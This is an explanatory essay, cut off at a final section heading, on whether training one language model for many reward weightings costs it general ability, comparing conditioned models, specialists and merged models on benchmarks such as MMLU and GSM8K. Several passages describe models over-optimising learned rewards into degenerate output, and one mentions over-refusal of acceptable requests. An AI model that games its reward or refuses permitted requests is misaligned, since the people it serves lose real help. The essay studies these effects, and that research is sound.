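# Does training one language model for many reward weightings cost it general ability?

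## What preference-conditioned fine-tuning trains, and what it could damage

Preference-conditioned fine-tuning trains one language model to serve users who want different things from it. A developer picks a few qualities, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, and trains the model once. Users can then set how much each quality counts, with no further training. Researchers also call this steerable or multi-objective alignment. The more common practice is to fix the balance before training and give everyone the same model. In *Steerable Multi-Objective Group-Relative Preference Optimization with Jointly Trained Low-Rank Adapters*, Karouzos and Aletras (2026) explain that an adjustable balance is useful because priorities differ between applications and can change after release. Whether training for this reduces the model's ability to reason, recall facts or write code depends on what the training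 optimises.

### Fine-tuning against a reward

A language model's behaviour depends on its parameters, billions of numbers set by training on a large body of text. Fine-tuning is a later, much smaller round of training that adjusts those numbers, or a small addition to them, toward a particular behaviour. In the kind of fine-tuning discussed here, the model writes a response to a prompt, a scorer gives the response a number called the reward, and training makes high-reward responses more likely.

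Sometimes a short program can supply it, for instance by checking a sum. No program can check helpfulness, so developers train a reward model, a second language model that reads a prompt and a response and outputs one score. Its training data are pairs of responses to the same prompt, with a mark on the one that people preferred. He, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *One Model for All*, give the usual training target, which is to make

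log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) )

as large as possible on average. Here x is the prompt, y⁺ the preferred response, y⁻ the rejected one, and σ a function that turns any number into a probability. A gap of 1 between two scores corresponds to a 73% chance that a person prefers the higher-scoring response, and a gap of 2 to 88%. Only the gap carries meaning. The level of a score means nothing by itself, which becomes awkward once two reward models have to share a sum.

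A reward model is also only a stand-in for what people want, and a model that chases its score too hard can drift into strange text. Developers therefore tie the model to a reference model, a frozen copy from before the fine-tuning in question. The standard objective, as Lambert (2025) sets it out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, is to maximise

E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π ‖ π_ref )

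where π is the model in training, π_ref is the reference model, and E is an average over training prompts and over the responses that π writes to them. KL divergence measures how far π's output distribution has moved. To compute it, one takes the responses that π writes and averages log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x). A response that has become twice as probable as it was under the reference model contributes ln 2, about 0.69 nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms). The KL penalty charges β for every nat, so a large β keeps the model near its starting point and a small one leaves it freer to pursue reward.

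Fine-tuning toward one scalar reward in this way is single-objective alignment. The scalar may be a single reward or a fixed mixture of several.

### General capability and the tests that stand for it

General capability means performance on reasoning, knowledge, coding and instruction-following tasks that were not rewards in the fine-tuning. The objective above does not include these tasks. The reward covers what the developer chose to score, and the KL term penalizes drift on the training prompts, so training preserves or degrades a skill such as organic chemistry only as a side effect. Researchers commonly use five public benchmarks as a proxy for general capability.

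| Benchmark | Task | Score |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Four-option multiple-choice questions across 57 school, university and professional subjects | Share of correct choices |
| GSM8K | Grade-school mathematics word problems that take several steps | Share of final numbers that match the reference answer |
| GPQA | Graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry | Share of correct choices |
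| IFEval | Requests with instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit | Share of instructions, or of whole prompts, that the response satisfies |
| HumanEval | Short Python functions to write from a description | Share of problems whose code passes the unit tests |

Whether a benchmark measures general capability depends on what the model was trained to do. Karouzos and Aletras added two constraints on format, length or word use to GSM8K problems, then trained models on both correctness and compliance. A higher GSM8K score for those models shows that the training achieved its aim, but it isn't evidence about side effects. Their scorer also gives no credit for a correct number unless it is inside a complete pair of answer tags, so a score can fall because the model has lost skill or because it has stopped formatting its answers correctly.

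The alignment tax is the drop in general capability score from the reference model to the aligned model. The conditioning cost is the score of an aligned model trained for one weighting alone, minus the score of the preference-conditioned aligned model set to that weighting.

### One score from several rewards

A reward weighting is a list w of non-negative numbers that sum to 1 and set how much each reward counts. Many papers call it a preference vector. A response with rewards r₁ and r₂ gets the score w₁r₁ + w₂r₂.

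*Conditioned Language Policy* (Wang, Kidambi and colleagues, 2024) uses a toy case with one prompt and three possible answers. Suppose the first reward measures helpfulness and the second harmlessness. A full, unguarded answer earns (1, 0), a refusal earns (0, 1), and a careful partial answer earns (0.75, 0.75).

| Weighting (helpful, harmless) | Full answer | Refusal | Careful answer |
|---|---|---|---|
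| (0.9, 0.1) | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.75 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| (0.1, 0.9) | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.75 |

The full answer scores higher than the careful one at (0.9, 0.1) and lower at (0.5, 0.5). Their ranking reverses at a helpfulness weight of 0.75. At an extreme weighting, (1, 0) or (0, 1), only one reward counts. All three answers lie on the Pareto front, the set of trade-offs at which no reward can rise unless another falls.

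The weighted sum only makes sense if the rewards share a scale. If helpfulness scores on a prompt run from −10 to 10 and harmlessness scores from 0 to 1, helpfulness decides nearly every comparison at weights of (0.5, 0.5). To avoid this, Karouzos and Aletras sample a group of responses to each prompt and, for each reward separately, subtract the group's mean and divide by its standard deviation before applying the weights. The scale then varies from group to group, and they concede that the training need not maximise any fixed weighted sum of the raw scores. Models reported at (0.5, 0.5) in two different papers can therefore have been trained toward rather different targets.

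### Three ways to serve many weightings

The direct method is to train a separate model, called a specialist, for each weighting that anyone might want. Lee, Cho and Park (2026) point out in *Which Preferences to Train On?* that each weighting then needs its own training run and its own copy of the model. If the weights vary in steps of 0.1, covering every combination takes 11 specialists for two rewards, 66 for three and 286 for four. A coarser grid would need fewer but may not be adequate, because a small change in preference can require a quite different solution. Specialists are still the natural baseline for measuring damage, because each is trained on only one weighting.

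Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, proposed something much cheaper. Start from one model and fine-tune a separate copy on each reward alone. Then average the copies' parameters, number by number, in the proportions of the weighting:

θ(w) = w₁θ₁ + w₂θ₂

Two rewards require two training runs, no matter how many weightings users ask for. The user picks the mixture after training, either by setting it equal to the weighting or by trying several mixtures on sample prompts.

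It is not obvious that averaging the specialists' parameters should work, because a network's output is not a linear function of its parameters. Rame and colleagues rely on a hypothesis called linear mode connectivity, which in their version holds that the averaged model scores at least as well on every reward as the weighted average of the specialists' scores. They also hypothesize that the averaged models trace out the Pareto front. They attribute the connectivity to the specialists' shared pre-trained starting point, which keeps them close together, and note that it breaks down for networks trained from scratch. Both hypotheses concern the trained rewards, so neither implies anything about performance on MMLU.

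Merging specialist models can miss the best answer, as the three-answer case shows. Suppose the helpfulness specialist always gives the full answer and the harmlessness specialist always refuses. Wang and colleagues point out that no mixture of the two models' output probabilities can then produce the careful answer, even though it is the best one for every helpfulness weight between 0.25 and 0.75. Averaging the models' parameters is a different operation, but it also failed when they tried it on this toy problem. The example sets the KL penalty to zero. With a penalty, exactly optimal specialists would keep some probability on the careful answer, and mixing their outputs could recover it.

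The remaining method trains directly on the intermediate weightings. A preference-conditioned model takes the weighting as an input and learns to behave accordingly. The idea came from outside language modeling. *Training Over a Distribution of Hyperparameters for Enhanced Performance and Adaptability* (2024), a paper on classification, credits it to Dosovitskiy and Djolonga's loss-conditional training of 2020. That method draws a random weighting for each small batch of data and uses it both as an extra input to the network and as the weights in the loss.

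Wang and colleagues carry this over to language models. At each step they draw a prompt and a weighting, let the model write a response under that weighting, score the response on every reward, combine the scores with the same weighting, subtract the KL penalty and update the parameters. With a fixed β, the objective is to maximise

E over w ~ p of { E[ w · r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π(·|x, w) ‖ π_ref(·|x) ) }

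where p is the distribution from which the developer draws weightings and w · r is the weighted sum. (Their own version lets the strength of the penalty vary as well.) The weighting can enter as words in the prompt or by mixing adapters, which are small trainable low-rank matrices added to the model's frozen weight matrices; the common kind goes by the name LoRA.

The outer expectation is an average over weightings, so it can rise even as the model gets worse on some of them. In theory, the ideal solution is a set of models, and the number of models may grow exponentially with the number of rewards. Wang and colleagues assume that one large language model is expressive enough to approximate them all. Lee and colleagues likewise include the condition that the parameters have enough representational capability. If they don't, the model must do worse at something, and the objective has no term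 that protects general capability.

### Interference or counterweight

One reason to expect damage is that training for one reward may interfere with another. Each training step follows a gradient, the direction that raises the objective fastest. If the gradients for two rewards were at right angles, a small step along one would leave the other reward almost unchanged. According to *OrthAlign* (2025), they are not, so updates for different objectives interfere. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*, warn that naively aggregating conflicting preferences can make training unstable and produce poor trade-offs. Both papers concern harm to the objectives being trained. *A Better Spur Should Start From Each Objective* (2026) argues that core capabilities can suffer too. It says that adding a gradient for user preferences to one for basics such as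 accuracy and completeness can introduce components that work against the basics, often resulting in a significant alignment tax. That argument, however, assumes fixed weights and a model that takes no weighting as input.

Conditioning could plausibly do more damage to general ability than training for a single weighting. The weightings (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) may appear in the same batch, and one set of parameters has to produce both behaviours and learn when to switch between them. Because this is more to learn than a specialist (a model trained for one weighting) has, training may move the model further from its reference, changing parameters that also support arithmetic and chemistry. *Improving Policy Optimization with Generalist-Specialist Learning* (Jia, Li and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar effect in reinforcement-learning agents: those trained on many variations of an environment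 learned faster at first but then stalled at a worse level. Those agents were not language models, so the analogy is loose. Conditioning could also reduce interference, since a specialist for (0.5, 0.5) must settle a conflict within a single behaviour, whereas a conditioned model is given the weighting and can keep the behaviours separate. How much of the conflict this removes presumably depends on the model's spare capacity.

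The opposite expectation is that many targets protect the model from over-optimisation, because each reward has its own flaws and a response that exploits a flaw in one reward still has to score well on the others. People often describe this as protection against over-fitting, but Lambert distinguishes the two. An over-optimised model gets better at the reward, even on new prompts, while the quality that the reward was meant to track declines. An over-fitted model has memorised its training examples and does worse on new examples of the same task.

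In *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026), an image generator trained only on a reward for showing the requested objects produced simplified pictures with missing backgrounds. Adding a second reward for human preference brought back richer scenes, while a KL penalty alone mostly delayed the shortcuts. For language models, Lambert lists ensembles of reward models among the mitigations for over-optimisation, but he regards the problem as unavoidable when the reward is itself a learned model.

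The argument that a second reward limits over-optimisation of the first needs a correction before it applies to conditioned models. This protection comes from the weighted sum, and a specialist for (0.5, 0.5) trains on the same sum, so it gets the same protection without conditioning. Any advantage specific to the conditioned model must come from sharing parameters across weightings, and it should be easiest to see at an extreme weighting. At (1, 0), only the KL penalty restrains a specialist, while a conditioned model also has parameters that training at other weightings keeps pulling toward the second reward. If that pull restrains over-optimisation, the conditioned model should have at least as much general ability as the specialist at (1, 0), but if the pull only interferes, the conditioned model should have less.

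## Choosing the comparison that answers the question

Whether a preference-conditioned model has lost general ability depends on what one compares it with. Comparing it with the reference model measures the loss from the whole fine-tuning, while comparing it with a specialist for the same weighting measures the part of that loss that comes from serving many weightings with one model. A developer who has already decided to align the model, and only has to choose between one conditioned model and a set of specialists, needs the second comparison.

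### Splitting the total loss

At any weighting, the alignment tax and the conditioning cost add up to the total loss, because the specialist's score cancels. With C for the general capability score of each model,

(C_reference − C_specialist) + (C_specialist − C_conditioned) = C_reference − C_conditioned

*Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines the alignment tax as the score before alignment minus the score after. Anyone who applies that formula directly to a conditioned model gets the total loss and may report it as the tax.

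Either part can be negative. Fine-tuning sometimes raises a benchmark score, for instance by teaching the model to state its answer in the expected format, so a total near zero can hide a gain and a loss of similar size. The table below illustrates this with invented numbers. The reference model answers 60% of a benchmark's questions correctly, and all differences are in percentage points.

| Weighting (helpful, harmless) | Specialist | Conditioned model | Alignment tax | Conditioning cost | Total loss |
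|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 62 | 63 | −2 | −1 | −3 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 60 | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 61 | 57 | −1 | 4 | 3 |
| Average | 61 | 60 | −1 | 1 | 0 |

On average, the conditioned model matches the reference model exactly, so this comparison alone would make the training look harmless. At (0, 1), however, the conditioned model scores four points below the specialist. It lost three of those points relative to the reference model, and the fourth is an improvement that only the specialist made. The reverse mistake, blaming conditioning for the total loss, is just as easy to make. If the specialist and the conditioned model both fell to 55, the total loss would be five points, and conditioning would have caused none of it.

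### Average or worst weighting

In the example, the conditioned model loses one point on average across the three weightings and four points at worst. The average depends on how often users request each weighting. If 80% of requests came at (1, 0) and 10% at each of the other two, the conditioned model would gain 0.4 points on average, but users at (0, 1) would still lose four.

Research on multi-objective reinforcement learning has names for both summaries. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) describes expected utility, an average over users, and maximal utility loss, the worst case. It notes that the average needs a good prior over what users want. *Sample-Efficient Multi-Objective Learning via Generalized Policy Improvement Prioritization* (2023) writes the worst case as

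max over w of { v\*(w) − max over π in Π of v(π, w) }

where v\*(w) is the best achievable utility at w, Π is the set of trained policies and v(π, w) is the utility of policy π at w. Putting the specialist's capability score in place of v\*(w), and the conditioned model's score in place of the inner maximum, gives the worst conditioning cost. The parallel isn't exact. No policy can beat v\*(w), but a conditioned model can beat a specialist on general capability, because neither trained for it.

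The inner maximum can mislead when used to evaluate conditioned models. Expected utility also includes this maximum, and *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning* (2026) warns that it can therefore overstate what users get. Someone who asks for (0, 1) gets the model's behaviour at (0, 1), even if another setting would have served them better. In the invented example, taking the best conditioned score across settings would put 63 in every row and hide the loss.

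Results are quite likely to be uneven across weightings in practice. Lee and colleagues argue that training on an average over weightings leaves the hard ones under-trained, and which ones are hard depends on the rewards. They therefore shift the sampling during training toward the weightings on which the model currently performs worst, and they report its performance on the worst one. But they measure performance with the rewards used in training, and the weighting with the worst reward need not be the one where the model loses the most general ability.

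### What to hold equal

A specialist and a conditioned model can also differ in how long they were trained, how many of their parameters were trained and how far their training progressed. Any of these differences can produce a gap in general ability that has little to do with conditioning.

Karouzos and Aletras trained their conditioned model on 32,000 responses and each of five specialists on 32,000, for a specialist total of 160,000. Every run made 500 updates, so each model had the same number of steps in which to drift from the reference model. But a specialist uses all its responses for one weighting, while the conditioned model spreads them over several, which should favour the specialist on reward. If the five specialists shared 32,000 responses instead, each would get 6,400. The number per weighting would then also be equal, provided the conditioned model divided its responses evenly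 among the same five weightings. However, a specialist that stopped after a fifth of the updates would probably have moved less from the reference model, so this comparison would favour the specialist on retained ability.

Equal runs suit someone who wants to know what conditioning does to a model trained for the usual length, while equal totals suit a developer with a fixed amount of compute. The difference in total compute can be large. Training eleven specialists took Lee and colleagues 101.94 GPU hours, about 9.3 each, while training one conditioned model took 8.95. Splitting those 8.95 hours among the eleven specialists would have given each less than an hour.

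Differences in the number of trainable parameters raise a similar problem. On Qwen3.5-9B, each of Karouzos and Aletras's specialists has one rank-8 adapter with 6.6 million parameters. Their conditioned model has two such adapters, with 13.2 million parameters, and the five specialists together have 33.1 million. At the weighting (0.5, 0.5), both of the conditioned model's adapters are active, so it has more capacity than a specialist both to fit the rewards and to disturb other abilities. At (1, 0), the coefficient on one adapter is zero, so the conditioned model has as many active parameters as a specialist. A loss of general ability that appeared only at middle weightings could therefore come from adapter size, and a comparison with rank-16 specialists would help rule that out.

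The training algorithm has to match as well. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) fine-tuned a three-billion-parameter model on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, either by supervised fine-tuning, which imitates given answers, or by reinforcement learning, which rewards the model's own successful answers. At similar accuracy on the new task, the supervised models had lost much more on unrelated benchmarks, including MMLU and HumanEval. Comparing a conditioned model trained by imitation with a specialist trained by reinforcement learning would confuse this difference with any loss of ability caused by conditioning.

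Even with equal training, one model may earn more reward than the other, and higher reward tends to come with lower general ability. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023) found that performance on standard language tasks fell further as reward rose during training. A specialist may therefore have a lower capability score only because it earned more reward. To account for this, Shenfeld and colleagues trained dozens of models with different settings and plotted performance on the new task against performance on the old ones. They then compared the best trade-offs that each algorithm could reach.

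The same approach would work here, with one plot per weighting and several checkpoints of each model. We could then compare general capability at equal reward. If the conditioned model loses more ability for the same reward, this comparison correctly attributes the extra loss to conditioning. But it excludes reward levels that only the specialist can reach, so the plots should show them.

When two models are compared at equal reward, their individual rewards should roughly match, not only the weighted sum. At weights of (0.5, 0.5), rewards of (2, 0) and (1, 1) have the same weighted sum but describe very different models. It also helps to score both models with a reward model that neither trained against. Rewards-in-Context, a method that writes target reward values into the prompt, did well under the reward models it trained with, but its results collapsed when Lee and colleagues rescored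 existing responses with unfamiliar ones.

The remaining candidate is KL divergence. Equal penalties don't guarantee equal divergence: Karouzos and Aletras set β to 0.2 by default but do not report the divergence that each model reached. There is some reason to match on it. Shenfeld and colleagues found that the divergence on the new task's prompts predicted forgetting, with an R² of 0.96 in a small image-classification experiment and 0.71 in language models. (They averaged over the original model's outputs, whereas the usual penalty averages over the fine-tuned model's, so the two can give different numbers for the same pair of models.)

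Other papers report weaker correlations between divergence and forgetting. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.52 across its models, methods and datasets (an R² of about 0.27 for a straight-line fit). In *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026), the correlation was moderately positive on one dataset and often negative on another, but each figure was calculated from only six data points. Two models with equal divergence may therefore have forgotten different amounts.

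Matching on divergence may also remove the effect under study. Suppose a conditioned model needs a divergence of 12 nats to reach the reward that a specialist reaches at 8. Any ability lost over the extra 4 nats is due to conditioning, and a comparison at 8 nats leaves it out. It seems better to measure the ability gap at equal reward and then use the divergences to help explain it.

### Why retention alone proves little

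A model that fine-tuning leaves unchanged keeps all its abilities, and some conditioned models in published comparisons show almost no change in reward. Karouzos and Aletras built their own versions of two earlier methods, Panacea and PRISM, and trained them for helpfulness and harmlessness on Qwen3.5-9B. They report hypervolume, the area of the reward plot below and to the left of at least one of a model's settings. Hypervolume was 0.6850 for the untrained model, 0.6906 for Panacea and 0.6958 for PRISM, compared with 0.8735 for their own method. Across eleven weightings, the average helpfulness score varied by 0.16 for Panacea and by 1.93 for their own method.

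An unchanged MMLU score for that Panacea model would be weak evidence that conditioning does little harm to general ability, since the model had gained little reward and barely responded to the weighting. Retention figures should therefore be reported with the reward gained. These were reimplementations in a short shared training setup, so the results don't show that Panacea generally fails to learn.

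A small gain in reward doesn't prove that a model hardly changed, either. When Karouzos and Aletras trained the smaller Qwen3-4B with their version of the method from He and colleagues' *One Model for All*, its hypervolume fell from 0.6204 to 0.5272, so its behaviour had clearly changed for the worse. The KL divergence would help to distinguish a model that hardly changed from one that changed without improving.

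### Two meanings of "alignment tax"

Papers on steerable models often claim to reduce the alignment tax, but they don't all use the term to mean a loss of general ability. *Rethinking the Role of Proxy Rewards in Language Model Alignment* (2024) uses it for worse performance on other language tasks after alignment. *Controllable Preference Optimization* (Guo, Cui and colleagues, 2024) uses it for conflict among the alignment objectives, as when more harmlessness brings less helpfulness. Both papers cite Ouyang and colleagues (2022) for the term.

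*A Comprehensive Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) sets out both meanings and discusses Guo and colleagues' method in connection with conflict among objectives. Other papers mix the two meanings. Chen and colleagues, for example, apply the term to "reduced task performance or over-refusal". Over-refusal, which means declining acceptable requests, makes a model less helpful but can occur without any loss of knowledge.

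Guo and colleagues add tags to the prompt to request a level for an objective, such as 5 for helpfulness. This differs slightly from a reward weighting, because training rewards closeness to the requested level for objectives with a tag and higher scores for the others. They started from Mistral-7B and used supervised fine-tuning, followed by a version of direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the model on preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model.

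They measured helpfulness on MT-Bench, a set of open-ended conversations. They measured honesty on HaluEval 2.0, which tests for fabricated claims, and harmlessness on 200 attempts from HackaPrompt to manipulate the model. GPT-4 scored the responses from 1 to 10. Their best baseline on the same data, Curry-DPO, trains on the objectives in separate rounds.

| Model | Helpfulness | Honesty | Harmlessness | Mean |
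|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 6.53 | 8.20 | 2.58 | 5.77 |
| Curry-DPO | 6.90 | 8.22 | 5.02 | 6.71 |
| Controllable, helpfulness tag | 7.11 | 8.30 | 3.37 | 6.26 |
| Controllable, honesty tag | 6.22 | 8.66 | 5.27 | 6.71 |
| Controllable, harmlessness tag | 4.09 | 6.37 | 7.30 | 5.92 |
| Controllable, headline result | 7.11 | 8.66 | 7.30 | 7.69 |

The headline result of 7.69 takes each score under the tag that suits the benchmark. No single tag gives a mean above Curry-DPO's 6.71. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that one tag can't balance all three objectives, and they argue that the method is meant to switch tags because users want different things from different prompts. Switching is reasonable when someone knows the kind of prompt in advance, but the baselines received no such information, so the comparison favors the tagged model.

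Their claim to mitigate the tax therefore covers only conflict among helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, for a user who can pick the right tag. It doesn't extend to general capability, because they ran no test such as MMLU or GSM8K. MT-Bench includes some reasoning, mathematics and coding questions, but they used it to measure helpfulness, one of the trained objectives.

Under the harmlessness tag, the model scores 4.09 on MT-Bench, 2.44 points below plain supervised fine-tuning. Most of that drop probably comes from behaviour the tag switches on rather than from lost ability, because the same parameters score 7.11 under the helpfulness tag. A specialist trained only for harmlessness might refuse just as often and score just as badly. Guo and colleagues give no MT-Bench score for such a specialist, so it's unclear from their results how much of the drop, if any, comes from training one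 model for many weightings.

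## How much general ability single-objective alignment loses

The baseline for judging a conditioned model is the general ability that a model already loses when it is aligned to a single objective. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) credits Askell and colleagues (2021) with the first study of this loss, known as the alignment tax. They used mild interventions, such as prompting, which did not harm large models.

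Reinforcement learning did more damage. In 2022 Ouyang and colleagues trained GPT-3 against a reward model to make InstructGPT, and it got worse at reading comprehension and at French-to-English translation. They undid much of this by continuing some ordinary pretraining alongside the reinforcement learning, which adds a term to the usual objective:

γ · E[ log π(z) ]

Here z is a passage of pretraining text and γ sets its weight. Researchers call this use of pretraining text replay. People liked the resulting model's responses about as much as before. However, someone who fine-tunes a downloaded model usually can't access its pretraining text and has to find a substitute.

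Lin and colleagues made a broader study in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025), they found losses in translation, reading comprehension and question answering, and the remedy that worked best was to average the models from before and after alignment:

θ(α) = (1 − α)θ_ref + αθ_aligned

This averages weights as in rewarded soups, with the reference model as one of the models averaged. Moving α from 1 toward 0 lowers reward and recovers general ability, and the method is useful if ability recovers faster than reward falls. The survey also reports that some loss remained.

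The two remedies would also work on a conditioned model, so a fair comparison would apply them to both the specialist and the conditioned model. Averaging may suit the conditioned model less well. The reference model does not respond to the reward weighting, so averaging with it would presumably make the conditioned model less responsive to the weighting a user requests.

### How preference data changes the loss

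In *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models*, Kim, Lian and colleagues (2026) measured the alignment tax on two instruction-tuned models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They trained with DPO on HH-RLHF, a public collection of human judgements between pairs of chatbot responses. Each run used either the helpfulness data (43,835 training pairs) or the harmlessness data (42,537). In a two-reward setup, each trained model would therefore be a specialist with all the weight on one reward.

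Training on all the helpfulness data lowered Llama's average over five benchmarks from 76.86 to 71.51. GSM8K fell from 84.91 to 76.27 and IFEval from 80.55 to 70.68. MMLU fell less, from 68.78 to 66.22. The table gives the change in points for all four full-data runs. ARC-Challenge consists of multiple-choice science questions.

| Benchmark | Llama, helpfulness | Llama, harmlessness | Qwen, helpfulness | Qwen, harmlessness |
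|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | −2.56 | −3.12 | −0.47 | −0.49 |
| ARC-Challenge | −2.05 | −3.76 | 0.00 | −0.77 |
| IFEval | −9.87 | −6.43 | −5.99 | −2.84 |
| HumanEval | −3.66 | −5.48 | −4.88 | 0.00 |
| GSM8K | −8.64 | −8.34 | −0.23 | −3.34 |
| Average | −5.35 | −5.42 | −2.31 | −1.49 |

Llama lost more than twice as much general ability as Qwen when trained on the same data with much the same recipe, so the loss measured on one model family is a poor guide to the loss on another.

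Much of the loss in general ability came with little extra alignment. Kim and colleagues measured alignment as the share of held-out pairs for which the model gives the preferred response a higher probability than the rejected one. This tests how the model ranks existing texts, which isn't quite the same as how well it writes. On helpfulness, training on the full data raised Llama's share by 3.76 points. Training on a random 5% of the data raised it by 3.16 points and left the benchmark average at 74.77, so the subset gave 84% of the gain with 39% of the loss. At their batch size of 128 and three passes over the data, this works out to about 1,030 updates for the full set and about 50 for the subset.

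They then asked which pairs do the damage. Their selection method, BALIGN, gives each pair three risk scores.

The first score uses the reference margin, which is the average log-probability per token (a word or part of one) of the preferred response under the reference model, minus the same average for the rejected response. A large positive margin means the model already favours the preferred response and has little to learn. A large negative margin means training must reverse a strong preference for the rejected response. Kim and colleagues expect the parameters to move a long way in both cases, and for Llama they weight a positive margin three times as heavily as a negative one.

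Another score is the difference in length between the two responses. DPO tries to widen a margin m, the amount by which training has raised the log-probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. They split it as

m = r̄ · Δℓ + ( r̄⁺ − r̄⁻ ) · ℓ̄

where r̄⁺ and r̄⁻ are the average changes per token for the preferred and rejected responses, r̄ is their mean, Δℓ is the difference in length and ℓ̄ the average length. If Δℓ is large, the model can widen the margin by making every token a little more probable, or a little less, without learning what separates a good response from a bad one.

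The remaining score measures how much vocabulary a pair shares with text from general-capability datasets. BALIGN rescales each of the three scores to between 0 and 1, adds them (for Qwen, shared vocabulary counts double) and keeps the 5% of pairs with the lowest total. Each cell below shows the change in the benchmark average, then the gain in alignment.

| Model and objective | All data | Random 5% | BALIGN's 5% |
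|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, helpfulness | −5.35 / +3.76 | −2.09 / +3.16 | −0.86 / +4.61 |
| Llama, harmlessness | −5.42 / +8.67 | −1.08 / +7.00 | −0.93 / +10.82 |
| Qwen, helpfulness | −2.31 / +3.33 | −1.13 / +1.92 | −0.38 / +3.39 |
| Qwen, harmlessness | −1.49 / +8.06 | −0.70 / +3.46 | −0.13 / +8.37 |

Most of BALIGN's reduction in lost general ability seems to come from shorter training rather than from its choice of data. Compared with training on the full data, BALIGN cut Llama's loss of general ability by 4.49 points on each objective, but random selection cut it by 3.26 points on helpfulness and 4.34 on harmlessness. BALIGN has a clearer advantage in alignment, where it beat random selection every time. Kim and colleagues also tuned BALIGN's settings on held-out questions from the same benchmarks, an advantage that random selection didn't have.

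There is better evidence that the content of the data matters. Researchers sorted the pairs by one score at a time, cut them into five equal groups and trained a separate Llama model on each, so every model got the same amount of training. When the pairs were sorted by reference margin, the model trained on the lowest-risk group lost 0.08 points of general ability and the one trained on the highest-risk group lost 3.48. For length difference, the losses were 0.38 and 2.19. Shared vocabulary barely affected the loss of general ability, but the alignment gain fell from 3.80 points in the group that shared least to 1.67 in the group that shared most.

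Short training doesn't guarantee that a model keeps its general ability either. Selective DPO, a rival method that keeps the pairs on which auxiliary models have the lowest loss, also used only 5% of the data. With it, Llama's helpfulness fell by 5.18 points, almost as much as with the full set, though its alignment gain of 5.64 points was the largest of any method.

I would not rely on the small differences in these tables. The tables give one score per setting, with no spread across training runs, and HumanEval has only 164 problems, so each problem is worth 0.6 points. Llama's HumanEval score fell 7.3 points after training on the random helpfulness subset and 3.7 after training on everything, which looks a lot like noise.

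### Preference training that left most benchmarks alone

Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *MaPPO*, also ran DPO on models of this size, and most of their scores held steady or rose. MaPPO is their variant of DPO. It minimises

−log σ( β log[ π(y⁺|x) / π_ref(y⁺|x) ] − Δ · β log[ π(y⁻|x) / π_ref(y⁻|x) ] )

where Δ, between 0 and 1, is the gap between the scores that a reward model gives the two responses. At Δ = 1 this is ordinary DPO. When the two responses are almost equally good, Δ is near 0 and the model gets little benefit from pushing the rejected one down.

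| Benchmark | Llama-3-8B before | DPO | MaPPO | Qwen2.5-7B before | DPO | MaPPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 70.4 | 77.0 | 82.0 | 73.5 | 73.2 | 73.8 |
| GPQA | 30.2 | 27.5 | 29.5 | 31.5 | 32.0 | 33.1 |
| MMLU | 62.4 | 62.7 | 63.2 | 71.8 | 71.9 | 72.0 |
| HellaSwag | 78.6 | 79.5 | 80.1 | 62.1 | 62.0 | 62.1 |
| TruthfulQA | 53.7 | 51.5 | 58.2 | 56.4 | 57.1 | 59.2 |
| GSM8K | 73.4 | 75.5 | 79.5 | 81.7 | 71.3 | 80.1 |

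HellaSwag tests common sense, and TruthfulQA tests resistance to popular misconceptions. Under DPO, the average of the six scores rises by 0.8 points for Llama and falls by 1.6 for Qwen. Qwen's GSM8K score falls by 10.4 points, which accounts for all of the decline in its average. None of its other scores changes by more than 0.7.

Lan and colleagues' runs differed from Kim and colleagues' in several ways. Kim and colleagues used HH-RLHF, whose responses came from earlier Anthropic models. Lan and colleagues sampled eight responses per prompt from the model they were about to train, then kept the ones with the highest and lowest scores from a reward model. Shenfeld and colleagues' results suggest that training on a model's own outputs probably disturbs it less. Lan and colleagues' learning rate, which scales the size of each update, was 5 × 10⁻⁷, a tenth of Kim and colleagues'. Their prompts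 came from UltraFeedback, a broad set of instructions, so IFEval may be close to what the training rewarded. Both groups set β to 0.1 and the batch size to 128, so neither setting can explain the contrast.

The contrast is rather puzzling because Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct appears in both studies. After training on HH-RLHF helpfulness, it lost 6 points on IFEval and almost nothing on GSM8K. After training on its own responses to UltraFeedback prompts, it lost 10 points on GSM8K and almost nothing on IFEval. The same starting model can therefore lose different abilities depending on the training, and a lower learning rate didn't prevent a large loss.

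Lan and colleagues' account of how DPO goes wrong offers a possible explanation. DPO rewards only the gap in likelihood between two responses, so a model can widen it while making both less likely. In their example, two correct solutions to a word problem have reward scores of 0.95 and 0.91. DPO lowered the log-probability of the better solution from −14.3 to −121.5, while MaPPO raised it to −10.4. On held-out pairs with a reward gap of at most 0.1, DPO made both responses less likely 75.9% of the time and MaPPO 22.6%. If maths prompts often produce two correct solutions, much of DPO's training would make correct solutions less likely. That would fit with Qwen staying at 80.1 on GSM8K under MaPPO, though the link is conjecture.

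Drawing fresh responses from the model during training did not solve the problem. Qwen still scored 73.2 on GSM8K after three rounds of sampling and DPO training.

### When a change of format looks like lost skill

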